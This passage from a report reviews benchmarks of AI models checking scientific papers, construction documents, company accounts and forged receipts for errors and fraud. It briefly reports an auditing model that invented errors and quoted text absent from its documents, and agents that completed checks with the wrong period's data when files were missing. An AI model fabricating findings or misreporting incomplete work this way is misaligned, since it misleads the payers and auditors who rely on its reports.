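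The 6.1% precision figure is probably too low. Son and colleagues counted every flag that was not on their list as wrong because they thought further errors were highly unlikely, but later searches have found several in the average paper. The recall figure is inflated in one way, because the researchers had removed errors that a reader could find only with outside data, code or another paper.

In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 29 errors in equations and proofs from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. The model found 16 (55%) when it read each paper once. The Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which runs on the same model, found 26 (90%). PAT divides a paper into sections, spends more computation on the difficult ones, and merges the results into one report. In one case Gemini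 alone accepted a false mathematical claim, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the paper's main theorem.

Models clearly improved in that year, but a comparison with o3's 21.1% exaggerates the improvement. o3 was tested on all kinds of error, including reused images, and scored by a stricter grader. The newer model's training data may also have included some of the retraction notices. Jayaram and colleagues do not report precision for this test. When they offered PAT to authors at two computer science conferences, 56% of respondents at one and 65% at the other described the feedback as mostly or entirely factual. A large minority apparently had to sort through a good deal of incorrect feedback.

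### Errors that nobody had noticed

Lovering and colleagues, who built the FIND test, also ran GPT-5 on 50 papers in computational linguistics. Besides errors already known, it flagged 196 possible inconsistencies, and two of the researchers judged 136 (about 70%) to be legitimate. That is about three undiscovered inconsistencies per paper, compared with about one per financial document. Twenty-five of the papers had an inconsistency that their authors later corrected, and GPT-5 found 12 of these. None of the inconsistencies it found changed a paper's conclusions.

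In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 check 2,500 published AI papers for objective mistakes, with a second pass to remove false flags. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. The researchers examined 316 flags from 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. GPT-5 had rated at least one flag in each of those 60 papers as potentially serious, so precision may differ in other papers. To measure recall, the researchers planted 90 mistakes in their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. Very roughly, these figures imply that the average paper has six or seven real mistakes, of which the checker finds about four.

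If peer-reviewed papers contain that many mistakes, there isn't much point in asking a model whether a technical report contains an error. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three open models a question like this about published articles. All three reported "clear errors" in most of the articles, and Gemma 3 27B reported them in almost every one. As with financial reports, the payer needs to know which errors matter, and Bianchi and colleagues measured something close to this. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, human reviewers marked 86 as potentially substantive and GPT-5 marked 76, but only 62 were on both lists.

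GPT-5 needed outside knowledge to flag one of the errors. A paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs, but the true figure is about 0.3 million. The model had no search tool, so it must have learned the size in training. It could not have learned this way how many samples a laboratory took from a particular warehouse.

### Planted errors and newer models

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and concerned numbers, mathematics, citations, and general matters such as a result that did not fit the method. The researchers tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with two prompts, a one-sentence request for a referee's report and a 978-line prompt with detailed instructions. The table gives the percentage of planted errors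 that each system found.

| System | Prompt | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Short | 11.9 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Long | 37.3 | 51.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Short | 36.7 | 43.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Long | 53.3 | 72.2 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7 with tools) | Short | 28.8 | 34.4 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7 with tools) | Long | 61.0 | 73.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Short | 60.5 | 63.9 |
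| GPT-5.5 | Long | 61.3 | 81.1 |
| Skepthical | Own instructions | 70.6 | 76.7 |

Skepthical, the researchers' own system, combines models from three companies with separate checks on mathematics, numbers and citations. Its lead on astrophysics papers nearly disappeared when the researchers gave GPT-5.5 a shorter version of the long prompt, which raised that model's score to 68.9%.

Claude Code had the same tools with a long prompt and a short one. With the long prompt, it wrote 21 programs to check the astrophysics papers and found 91% of the numerical errors. With the short prompt, it wrote none and found 42%. A payer that buys a model with calculation tools therefore can't assume the model will use them to check a document.

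Zubeldia and colleagues also ran every system on unaltered copies of the papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags were clearly false, but across the leading systems, 30% of mathematical flags were false on astrophysics papers and 67% on machine-learning papers. These percentages are shares of flags, so they can't be compared with the false-alarm rates for financial statements. Other models did most of the judging, and a human checked the grading of planted errors for only one paper.

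Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields. GPT-5.5 found 60% of them with a single prompt and 72% as part of OpenAIReview, a program that goes through a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary of its definitions and claims. The summary lets the model compare passages that are far apart, which was difficult in long financial documents. Recall for faulty reasoning rose from 37% to 68%. Users who voted on the program's comments complained mostly about false alarms and nitpicks.

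In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 again did best, finding 71. Different systems missed different errors, so together they found 93. But the eleven systems in the results made 3,641 comments, or 364 per paper including duplicates, and Litvak did not measure how many were correct.

Across the three tests, GPT-5.5 found 60% to 81% of the planted errors, depending on the papers and the instructions. Stronger models came out later in 2026 and would probably do better.

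### Missing information

The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the authors reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged that it was missing. A builder could exploit the same weakness by testing four concrete samples, leaving out the one that failed, and accurately reporting the results and average of the other three.

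A checker may also accept a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support, such as a claim about a whole floor based on samples from one corner. *VADE* (2026) tested a simple inspector that received an analysis together with its evidence. The inspector caught most numerical errors and most cases of missing evidence, but missed 7 of 12 conclusions that went beyond the evidence.

An independent record of the event makes omissions easier to find. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), an audit compared 98 clinical notes with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Omissions in documents about building work are harder to find this way because the work rarely has a comparable record.

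### Looking up what a report cites

A checker has to open the documents that a technical report relies on. On the astrophysics papers, Skepthical found 47% of the planted citation errors, while no other system found more than 27%. Only Skepthical was designed so that it had to read the cited papers; Claude Code could have downloaded them but never did. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each found 58% of these errors with the long prompt and without looking anything up, slightly more than Skepthical's 53%. Zubeldia and colleagues think this is partly because the models know the machine-learning literature better. Site reports cite local codes and a project's own drawings, which models presumably know less well than the literature in either field.

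Human experts don't always look things up either. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 invented citations in 53 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper.

Lookups can also create false alarms. The program in *sciwrite-lint* (2026) found 67 of 68 planted reference errors with no false alarms when it used fixed rules, such as checking that each citation has a matching entry. But when the program ran its full set of checks, which included simple title searches for cited papers, a model classified 60% of 379 leading flags as false.

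Giving a model an incomplete record of replaced standards may be worse than giving it none. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether models notice that a cited internet standard has been replaced by a newer one. With a correct record of replacements, the models caught nearly every case. The researchers then removed 24 replacements from the record. From the texts of the standards alone, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each caught 23 of the 24. With the incomplete record to hand, GPT-5.5 caught 9 and Gemini caught 1. The models seem to have relied on the record rather than the texts. A model could miss an outdated concrete standard in an inspector's report in the same way.

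### Manipulated scientific figures

Technical reports often use images as evidence. *THEMIS* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models with 4,054 questions about manipulated figures. Most of the manipulations were synthetic, but 152 questions came from real cases in retracted papers. Depending on the task, the model had to name the manipulation, mark the altered area, or find text that contradicted the image. The table gives identification scores on the synthetic questions as percentages correct, except for image reuse, which is scored by F1.

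| Manipulation | GPT-5 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of two images spliced together | 44 | 63 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Object copied within an image | 73 | 87 (Qwen-VL-Max) |
| AI-generated content | 44 | 67 (InternVL3.5-8B) |
| Image reused, often after changes | 33 | 45 (Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision) |
| Text that contradicts the image | 61 | 66 (o4-mini-high) |

GPT-5 had the best overall score, 56.15%, but this is an index that is reduced for uneven performance, not the percentage of manipulated images detected. On the real cases of splicing and copying, the best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, identified 50% correctly, and GPT-5 44%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

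The results for reused images matter most for progress reports, where a contractor might send a photograph from another site, flipped and with the colours adjusted. GPT-5's F1 score on reused images fell from 38% with one alteration to 17% with three. In SPOT, o3 also did poorly on reused figures, finding none in four attempts, although the generally weaker GPT-4.1 found 44%.

### Construction documents

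*AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026) contains 196 tasks based on real drawings, specifications and related documents from public-sector building projects. For many tasks, experts planted a fault, such as a reference to the wrong drawing or a changed value in a specification. In 36 tasks, the model had to judge whether a contractor's submittal, which typically describes the products or materials the contractor plans to use, complied with the specifications and drawings. In another 16, it had to find conflicts between specifications and drawings.

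The researchers tested agents running on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents often couldn't find the right sheet, so they failed before they reached the engineering question. Tools that converted the drawings into structured, searchable data raised scores by an average of 21 points on conflicts between specifications and drawings, and by 32 points on technical questions about details. The same tools lowered scores by about four points when the agent had to judge whether a label matched the part of the drawing it pointed to. Each agent tried each task only once, and most of the researchers work for Nomic, which makes the tools.

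Some of the difficulty may come from the file format. *CivilCADBench* (2026), a test on civil engineering drawings, attributes leading models' failures to information that is lost when the designers' original files are printed. A payer could avoid part of this problem by asking for the originals.

### From papers to payment reports

None of these tests uses a report that a claimant submitted to get paid, and there may be no public test that does. AEC-Bench comes closest, but its documents mostly describe what a contractor is supposed to build. An inspection or milestone report describes what someone says they built, so a test using such reports would also need a record of the site's true state.

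Some of the findings should still apply because they depend more on the reading task than on the subject. A model that finds contradictions in a psychology paper but overlooks a deleted disclosure will probably do much the same with a laboratory report. It is also likely to skip calculations and cited standards unless the software forces it to check them. Giving a model many reports at once to clear a backlog is risky. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a model that received large batches of documents invented planted errors, giving page numbers and quoting text that appeared in none of the documents.

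The recall percentages are harder to apply to site reports. Models have trained on many papers but probably few private site reports, which suggests that recall would be lower on the reports. Short inspection forms could be easier to check, however, because they contain fewer figures to compare. The larger difference is motive. A researcher who plants an error normally leaves the surrounding text unchanged, whereas a contractor who wants the money has a reason to make the whole report consistent. The nearest evidence on wholly invented documents is *BadScientist* (2025), which found that models from that year were only slightly better than chance at recognising fabricated papers.

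## Detecting fraud in accounts that add up

Comparing one part of a file with another won't reveal fraud if the claimant has made the whole file consistent. Company accounts are easy to falsify this way because accounting software posts each entry to at least two accounts and updates all the statements to match. A false sale entered properly therefore produces accounts that balance, unlike the statements with one altered figure in Panda's test.

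### A sale booked three weeks early

Suppose the chair supplier is applying for a bank loan and its financial year ends on December 31. A customer has ordered 400 chairs for $100,000, and the supplier will ship them on January 20. The sale belongs in next year's accounts, but the owner records it on December 30. The chairs cost the supplier $60,000, so the software also takes that amount out of inventory. Ignoring tax, the accounts change as follows.

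| | Honest accounts | With the early sale |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,000,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Cost of goods sold | $600,000 | $660,000 |
| Other expenses | $350,000 | $350,000 |
| Profit | $50,000 | $90,000 |
| Cash | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Owed by customers | $120,000 | $220,000 |
| Inventory | $200,000 | $140,000 |
| Total assets | $400,000 | $440,000 |
| Debts | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Owner's equity | $250,000 | $290,000 |
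| Cash from operations | $30,000 | $30,000 |

In both columns, assets equal debts plus equity, because the early sale raises assets and equity by the same $40,000 as profit. The cash flow statement, which starts with profit, subtracts any increase in what customers owe and adds any fall in inventory, also adds up. A year earlier, customers owed $100,000 and inventory was $200,000. In thousands of dollars, the honest calculation is therefore 50 − 20 = 30, and the false one is 90 − 120 + 60 = 30. A model that checked every sum would correctly find no error in either column, but the bank would see a profit 80% higher than the real one.

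Accounts whose figures agree with one another are internally consistent, but they are true only if the figures match what happened. Here, that depends on whether the chairs had left the warehouse by December 31.

In the false accounts, customers owe the supplier 73 days' worth of sales instead of 44, and a good credit analyst would ask why. But an honest supplier that shipped a large order on December 30 would have the same accounts, so the analyst needs evidence from outside the accounts to tell the two apart.

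*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard check on recorded revenue, which is to trace a sale to the customer's order, the invoice and the shipping confirmation. In this case the order is genuine and the invoice may look fine, but the carrier's record dates the shipment January 20. Anyone who counted the stock on December 31 would have found $60,000 of chairs that were no longer in the books. The customer could also confirm that nothing had arrived. A bank statement would be less useful, because the customer will eventually pay in full.

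*Payroll Fraud Detection in Synthetic HR/ERP Graphs* (2026) describes a test built from simulated company records with seven patterns of fraud, such as a new vendor whose bank account belongs to an employee. Each fraud has a matching honest case with the same connections between people and accounts. Only the attached control records, such as a conflict-of-interest declaration, distinguish the two. The study compares rules and graph-based models rather than language models, but few tests of language models have such well-matched honest cases.

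### AuditFraudBench

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *AuditFraudBench*, tested models on real misstatements, which they took from 84 enforcement cases brought by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). For each case they collected company filings, corrected filings where these existed, and the SEC's description of the misconduct. They used this material for three tasks:

- **Profit attribution (34 items).** The model sees the original figures, the corrected figures and management's explanation of the company's performance. It has to judge whether the explanation correctly accounts for the change between the two sets of figures.
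- **Misleading passages (294 items).** The model sees only a passage from a filing, usually from management's discussion of the results, and has to judge whether it is misleading or fraudulent.
- **Type of fraud (295 items).** The model reads a description of the misconduct and chooses one of five categories, such as revenue timing, which would cover the early chair sale.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Reasoning" marks the versions of the Qwen models that work through a problem before answering.

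| Model | Profit attribution | Misleading passages | Type of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 4.1 | 52.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 6.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.1 | 5.8 | 49.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 6.5 | 42.0 |
| Qwen 8B | 100 | 4.1 | 50.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 100 | 5.8 | 43.4 |
| Qwen 8B, reasoning | 97.1 | 9.5 | 51.2 |
| Qwen 32B, reasoning | 97.1 | 24.5 | 50.5 |

GPT-5.5 labelled 12 of the 294 passages misleading, and the best model labelled 72. On profit attribution, five of the eight models got everything right and the other three each missed one item. Neither result supports a general fraud detection rate, low or high.

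Every explanation in the first task and every passage in the second was misleading, so a program that always answered "misleading" would have scored 100% on both. Without honest examples, the tasks can't measure the false-alarm rate, so Qwen 32B's lead could mean that it is better at spotting deception or just that it is more inclined to answer "misleading". If it also labelled a quarter of honest passages misleading, its answers would be of little use.

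The profit attribution prompt also reveals most of the answer. It includes the corrected figures, which show that the original ones were wrong, and management's explanation came from the original filing, so it could hardly explain the correction. At MQ Associates, for example, a reported profit of $1.2 million became a loss of $3.7 million. GPT-5.5 rejected management's explanation because it concerned growth between 1997 and 2000, while the correction was for 2002. The objection was fair, but the model never identified the real cause. The company had set aside too little for reductions in the bills it expected to collect.

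In the passage task, by contrast, the model may have no evidence of fraud. In one passage, the Tribune Company attributes a 2% rise in revenue in 2002 to improvements in publishing, broadcasting and other businesses. The SEC's case was about inflated newspaper circulation figures, which the passage doesn't mention. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the passage not misleading, and a person who read only this passage would probably have agreed. Some passages also contained stray pieces of a table of contents.

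Liu and colleagues argue that GPT-5.5 checks for false statements but not for what a company has left out. This is consistent with the trouble models had with deleted disclosures in research papers. GPT-5.5 cleared a passage from MQ Associates partly because the company admitted that its centers had grown more slowly than the market, which the model treated as a sign of balance. Still, a model can't be expected to identify which fact is missing from a paragraph when thousands of honest companies publish similar ones. If most passages it checks in practice are honest, clearing a paragraph with nothing suspicious in it may be sensible.

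A model can label a passage correctly based on the wrong evidence. A passage from Premier Financial Bancorp gave its total assets as $62 million and its loans as $332 million, which is impossible because loans are part of a bank's assets. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both called the passage misleading for this reason. The actual fraud involved hidden loan losses and fictitious loans, and both models might have missed it if the numbers had been consistent.

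In the third task, models classify frauds that someone else has already found. GPT-5.5 scored 52%, while always choosing revenue timing, the most common category, would have scored 37%. Some of the categories overlap. The models classified Tribune's fictitious newspaper sales as revenue timing, whose definition includes fictitious sales, but the answer key put them under narrative distortion because circulation isn't revenue.

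### Tests that include honest companies

*EDINET-Bench* (Sugiura, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) is a better test of whether a model can distinguish fraudulent accounts from honest ones. Its test set contains 122 fraudulent and 102 other annual reports from Japanese listed companies. The researchers identified the fraudulent reports by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the reasons companies gave for correcting earlier reports, then reviewing its selections by hand. In the prompt, they tell the tested model that an accountant has verified the report and that its numbers are consistent, and ask it to look for other signs of fraud.

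The main score, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a checker rates a randomly chosen fraudulent report as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Given the full text and tables, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.73, GPT-4o 0.69 and GPT-5 0.67. A random forest, a conventional statistical method, scored 0.75 after training on similar reports, using only a summary of key figures.

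The models could detect some signs of fraud, but not enough to decide a payment. GPT-5's yes-or-no verdicts were even less useful than its ranking. They had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true answers, where zero is chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 0.63 to 0.73 when it received the text as well as the tables, which suggests that the wording contains some clues. But some of these clues may be poor, since models sometimes cited the auditor's good reputation as a reason to trust the accounts.

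The models are from 2024 and 2025, and each had only one annual report to work from. The honest group may also include undiscovered frauds. Sugiura and colleagues recommend giving models the wider range of evidence that professionals use, including receipts, meeting minutes and reports from similar companies.

### How experienced auditors do

Auditors also struggle to recognise fraud from what managers say. In *Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives* (2017), Hobson, Mayew and colleagues asked 31 auditors, with an average of 24 years' experience, to judge companies from their basic financial statements and several minutes of the chief executive's answers to analysts. Each auditor assessed four companies from a group of ten, half of them fraudulent. They correctly judged 43% of the fraudulent companies and 83% of the honest ones.

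Some of the auditors first read a short note saying that people often feel uncomfortable when they lie. These auditors correctly judged 70% of the fraudulent companies and 72% of the honest ones. Hobson and colleagues think auditors learn with experience to avoid false accusations, which can upset clients and push an audit over budget, and that the note counteracted this habit. The note may help less with other companies, because the researchers chose most of the ones in the study for large differences in the signs of discomfort in executives' voices. One of the researchers says in a University of Illinois news article that the note didn't help less experienced people, who did no better than chance.

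Comparing the auditors' 43% with GPT-5.5's 4% on misleading passages would be unfair, because the auditors knew that about half of the companies were fraudulent and had much more to read. Their task was closer to the one in EDINET-Bench, though the companies and the measures differ. Hobson and colleagues also cite two older studies in which fewer than half of audit partners found fraud that researchers had planted in case files.

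If 10 of 1,000 companies were fraudulent, the auditors who had read the note would catch 7 of them instead of about 4, but they would also wrongly suspect about 277 honest companies instead of 168.

### Fraud in journal entries

An auditor inside the company can examine the journal entries, the individual records that add up to the published accounts. Each entry has a date, accounts, amounts and often a short description. Auditors use rules to flag suspicious entries, but Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data*, note that the resulting lists are often very long.

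*AuditCopilot* (Kadir, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could shorten them. One test used 5,000 groups of entries from a simulated ledger, including 50 anomalous groups. The researchers compared six language models with standard audit rules and with Isolation Forest, a statistical method for flagging records that are easy to separate from the rest.

| Checker | Anomalies found (of 50) | False alarms (of 4,950) | Flags that were correct |
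|---|---|---|---|
| Audit rules | 50 | 942 | 5% |
| Isolation Forest | 50 | 169 | 23% |
| Gemma 2B | 49 | 685 | 7% |
| Gemma 7B | 50 | 68 | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39 | 78 | 33% |
| Mistral 8B | 48 | 12 | 80% |
| Mistral Small 22B | 49 | 711 | 6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50 | 466 | 10% |

Mistral 8B raised only 12 false alarms, against 942 for the rules. But three of the six models, including GPT-5-mini, raised more false alarms than Isolation Forest. Kadir and colleagues report a precision of 0.55 for GPT-5-mini, but that figure averages its precision on anomalies with its near-perfect precision on normal entries. Only 50 of the 516 entries it flagged were anomalies.

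The language models also had help from their prompt, which included summary statistics about the ledger and Isolation Forest's classification of each entry. In a second test, on a real company's anonymised ledger, Gemma 7B found 256 of 329 anomalies with 32 false alarms. When the researchers removed Isolation Forest's classifications from the prompt, Gemma's false alarms rose to 1,973.

The company data in that second test included no proven fraud, so the researchers used the results of audit rules as the correct answers. A model could score well by agreeing with the rules and still miss fraud that the rules don't catch. In the simulated ledger, the program that produced the data also determined what counted as anomalous.

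The early chair sale might look normal in either ledger because it has a real customer and uses the usual accounts, and many companies record large sales in the last week of December. An anomaly detector flags unusual entries, but someone committing fraud has good reason to make an entry look normal.

A detector can also find many anomalies while missing whole categories of them. In *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026) planted five types of anomaly in four real ledgers and checked which ones an auditor would find near the top of each detector's ranked list. The detectors were conventional models rather than language models. On the largest ledger, with about 280,000 postings, three detectors put an average of 98 anomalies in the first 100 places, but at least 95.8 of those were of one type, postings to an account the company had never used before.

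Another method found only a third as many anomalies but covered more types. On a public ledger, anomalies that depended on a relationship between entries almost never appeared in the first 1,000 results from the detectors that worked without labels. Feedback from reviewers mostly helped the model find more anomalies of the types it already found. It raised the number of anomalies found per 100 reviews from 40 to 68, but the average number of types only from 2.7 to 3.0 out of eight.

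### Giving a model more records

A model that can search for evidence should do better than one that reads a single passage, if the search extends beyond the accounts. The auditing task in *Herculean* doesn't test this, because the agent only has to reconcile reported and calculated values. In *AUDITFLOW* (2026), an agent called the Forensic Auditor compares figures across periods and checks their signs, sums and units. The early sale would pass the arithmetic checks, though comparing periods might draw attention to the rise in what customers owe.

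Reports from several years can be more revealing. Bai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AuditAgent*, assembled 1,570 fraud cases disclosed by China's securities regulator and had agents look for evidence across the companies' reports. In one example, a company made provision for 24% of certain customer debts in its 2022 annual report, 37% in the next interim report and 100% in the 2023 annual report. The rapid increase suggests that the first provision was too low. They found that their system recovered more of the evidence than general-purpose agents did, but testing only on known frauds can't show how often it would flag an honest company. Later reports are also of little use to a lender that has to decide before they are published.

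*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) describes an agent that starts with only a case number. Its instructions require it to request evidence from at least two sources before it answers "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate". Without the option to escalate, the agent would have to guess when evidence is missing. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026), a review of such systems, discusses one whose developers evaluated it on 500 credit-card investigations but reported no comparison with human analysts. The review also found few tests against people actively trying to deceive the system.

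An experiment outside accounting gives some idea of how much access to records helps a model find false claims. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol could find corrupted claims in scientific reports written by three AI systems. When the researchers withheld the underlying research records, the model's F1 scores fell to between 0.14 and 0.32, evidently because most of the information it needed was outside the reports.

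The closest test to a real audit is FinancialAuditBench, from September 2026. Huang and colleagues created records for six fictional companies, with an average of 179 files each, including bank statements and other evidence from third parties. Agents searched the files and completed the forms in which auditors record their work. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, meeting every grading criterion in 69% of attempts, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 66%. GPT-6 Astra did so in 44%. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in all eight attempts on only 44% of the tasks, so a payer who ran it once could get a worse result than its average.

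These scores measure the quality of routine audit work. There still seems to be no public test in which a current language model with access to outside records must distinguish real or realistic accounting frauds from matched honest cases. The mistakes in FinancialAuditBench suggest how an agent could miss a fraud even when the evidence is available. Huang and colleagues found that some agents confirmed customer payments from a report the client had prepared when they should have used the bank statement. Others read a summary of shipments around the year-end and concluded that the details were unavailable, although the full shipping log was in the files.

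Agents also tended to finish a check even when they lacked the files for it. One standard procedure is to review what happened after the year-end, but when the files for that period were missing, some agents used transactions from the year under audit instead. An agent that did this with the chair supplier would examine December's sales a second time and miss the January shipment.

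## Detecting forged and AI-generated documents

A carrier's record would expose the chair supplier's early sale, but only if the record is genuine. A payer who asks a claimant for more evidence usually gets another document, and a supplier who misdates a sale might also change the date on a shipping record. Image models have made such changes cheap. *AIForge-Doc* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates that altering one number on a photographed receipt costs about a cent.

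### Altered, generated and misused documents

Suppose an employee claims $480 for a night in a hotel. The employee may have paid $180 and changed the figure on the bill. An image model may have produced the whole bill, for a stay that never took place. Or the bill may be genuine, but from a family holiday that the employee describes as a business trip.

| Where to look | Altered bill | Generated bill | Genuine bill, false claim |
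|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Possible traces around the changed figure | Possible traces anywhere on the page | Nothing unusual |
| File structure | Possible remnants of the original or of the editing | No history from the hotel's billing system, perhaps a generator's watermark | Normal |
| Internal agreement | The new figure may conflict with others | Sums, dates or addresses may conflict | Everything agrees |
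| Issuer's records | The hotel has a different amount | The hotel has no such bill | The hotel confirms the bill |

Visual traces include a slightly different typeface or a break in the fine noise that a camera leaves across a photograph. A PDF also contains information that doesn't appear on the page, such as bookmarks and the name of the program that made the file. *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that combines such clues with the visible text to check medical certificates. If the payer accepts a photograph of a printout, most of this evidence is gone.

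Checking a bill's figures against each other can catch an employee who changed the total but left the room rate at $180. The hotel's records would expose both the altered and the generated bill, however good they looked. The hotel would confirm every detail of the holiday bill, so the employer would have to look at the employee's calendar or ask a colleague about the trip. Even a perfect forgery detector would clear this bill, because it is genuine. None of the test scores below measures how well a model detects this kind of false claim.

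### One changed number on a receipt

For AIForge-Doc, Wu and colleagues used image models to change one number on each of 4,061 real receipts and forms in nine languages. The change typically covered less than 1% of the image. They tested three detectors on 812 altered images and 812 genuine ones. The first, TruFor, is a general tool that looks for breaks in a photograph's noise pattern, among other clues. The second, DocTamper, was trained on documents edited with conventional software. The third was a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which they used to check whether a number had been digitally altered.

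| Detector | ROC-AUC | Accuracy at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| TruFor | 0.751 | 73.1% |
| DocTamper | 0.563 | 55.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.509 | 53.5% |

Guessing scores 0.5 on ROC-AUC, the ranking measure used in EDINET-Bench. In their developers' tests, TruFor had scored 0.96 on ordinary photographs and DocTamper had scored 0.98 on its developers' own test documents. The accuracy figures overstate how well all three detectors would work in practice, because they use whichever threshold worked best on the test images. A payer has to choose a threshold before knowing which receipts are fake.

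GPT-4o might have done better if the prompt had asked it to check the sums as well as look for digital alterations. Where the researchers changed a price or a total, they left the other amounts alone, so some of those receipts presumably no longer added up. But many of the altered numbers were in telephone numbers or addresses, which nothing else on the receipt could contradict. The test is also harder than real expense claims in one respect, because Wu and colleagues inspected every altered image and threw out the ones that looked wrong, whereas some claimants surely submit clumsy fakes.

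Forgeries made with a newer image model were even harder to detect. *When the Forger Is the Judge* (2026), by several of the same researchers, used more than 3,000 documents forged with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. According to ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn*, TruFor scored 0.599 on these and DocTamper 0.585. People identified the fakes correctly 50.1% of the time, no better than chance.

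The researchers also asked GPT-Image-2 to judge its own forgeries, and it called nearly 85% of them genuine. More detailed instructions made the results worse. The model has no memory of the images it has made, so it won't necessarily recognise its own work. The numbers it produces also fit their surroundings, so they presumably give it few signs of forgery. The 85% is only a miss rate, so it isn't enough to establish whether GPT-Image-2 can tell fakes from originals.

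### Unfamiliar forgeries

Detectors often learn the quirks of the forgeries in their training data and then fail on other forgeries. *DocForge-Bench* (Zhao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 detectors, exactly as their developers had released them, on eight collections of altered documents and other images containing text. The detectors mark the pixels they classify as altered, and F1 measures how well those marks match the real alterations. No detector met the paper's fairly low bar for reliability, an F1 of 0.3 on at least six of the eight collections.

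The DocTamper detector scored 0.914 on documents like those it had trained on, but 0.045 on a collection of altered receipts and 0.002 on a second collection of forged receipts. Another detector, ASCFormer, scored 0.779 on the first receipt collection without having trained on it. On the second, ASCFormer scored only 0.260, the highest of the 14 detectors, though that collection's test set had just 35 forged receipts.

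Part of the problem is the threshold at which a detector marks a pixel. If an employee changes 1% of a page and a detector marks 20% of it, including all of the changed part, the detector's recall is 100% but its precision is only 5%, so its F1 is below 0.10. TruFor marked roughly 15% to 25% of the pixels on some document collections where the real changes covered less than 1%. It was trained on photographs, in which the altered area is usually much larger.

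Other detectors scored the changed pixels higher than the rest, but nearly all of those scores fell below the standard threshold, so the detectors marked almost nothing. This problem is easier to fix. Resetting the threshold of one detector, PSCC-Net, using ten example images raised its F1 on one collection from 0.104 to 0.255, and using 200 raised it to 0.319. The same adjustment made some other detectors worse. It also requires known forgeries of the right kind, which a payer won't have when claimants start using a new tool.

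DocForge-Bench doesn't measure how often detectors flag genuine documents, because Zhao and colleagues scored them on forged images only. They left out 183 genuine receipts from one collection, for example. All eight collections in the benchmark also predate current AI editing tools.

Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*, give a better idea of false alarms. They took 545 photographs of documents and 545 other photographs and had the same image models redraw all of them. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of the genuine images. The best detector, DDA, caught 73% of the redrawn ordinary photographs but only 59% of the redrawn documents. At those rates, if 1% of receipts were fake, only about one in nine of the receipts DDA flagged would be fake.

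In a larger test called AIGDoc, Fu and colleagues ran nine existing detectors on 17 sets of documents, each half genuine and half generated or edited by AI. The best detector, PROBE, averaged 70.2% accuracy. Its accuracy was 99.5% on documents from one image generator but 51.2% on those from GPT-Image-2, so a vendor could truthfully advertise very different figures depending on which generator it tested.

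Detectors did worst on digital documents that had never been photographed, which is how many invoices arrive. One detector was only 17.5% accurate on a set of these. Half the documents were genuine, so to score that low it must have wrongly flagged at least 65% of the genuine ones. Most detectors are trained on photographs, and this one may have treated the clean look of a digital page as a sign of AI.

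Many detectors analyze only the middle of an image, which on a document may be blank paper, while the clearest traces tend to be where the text is dense. Fu and colleagues' own detector averaged 69.5% when analyzing the middle and 79.1% when analyzing the densest text. Training it on documents instead of ordinary photographs raised the average to 85.3%, but it still scored only 65.6% and 50.0% on the two sets of edited digital documents.

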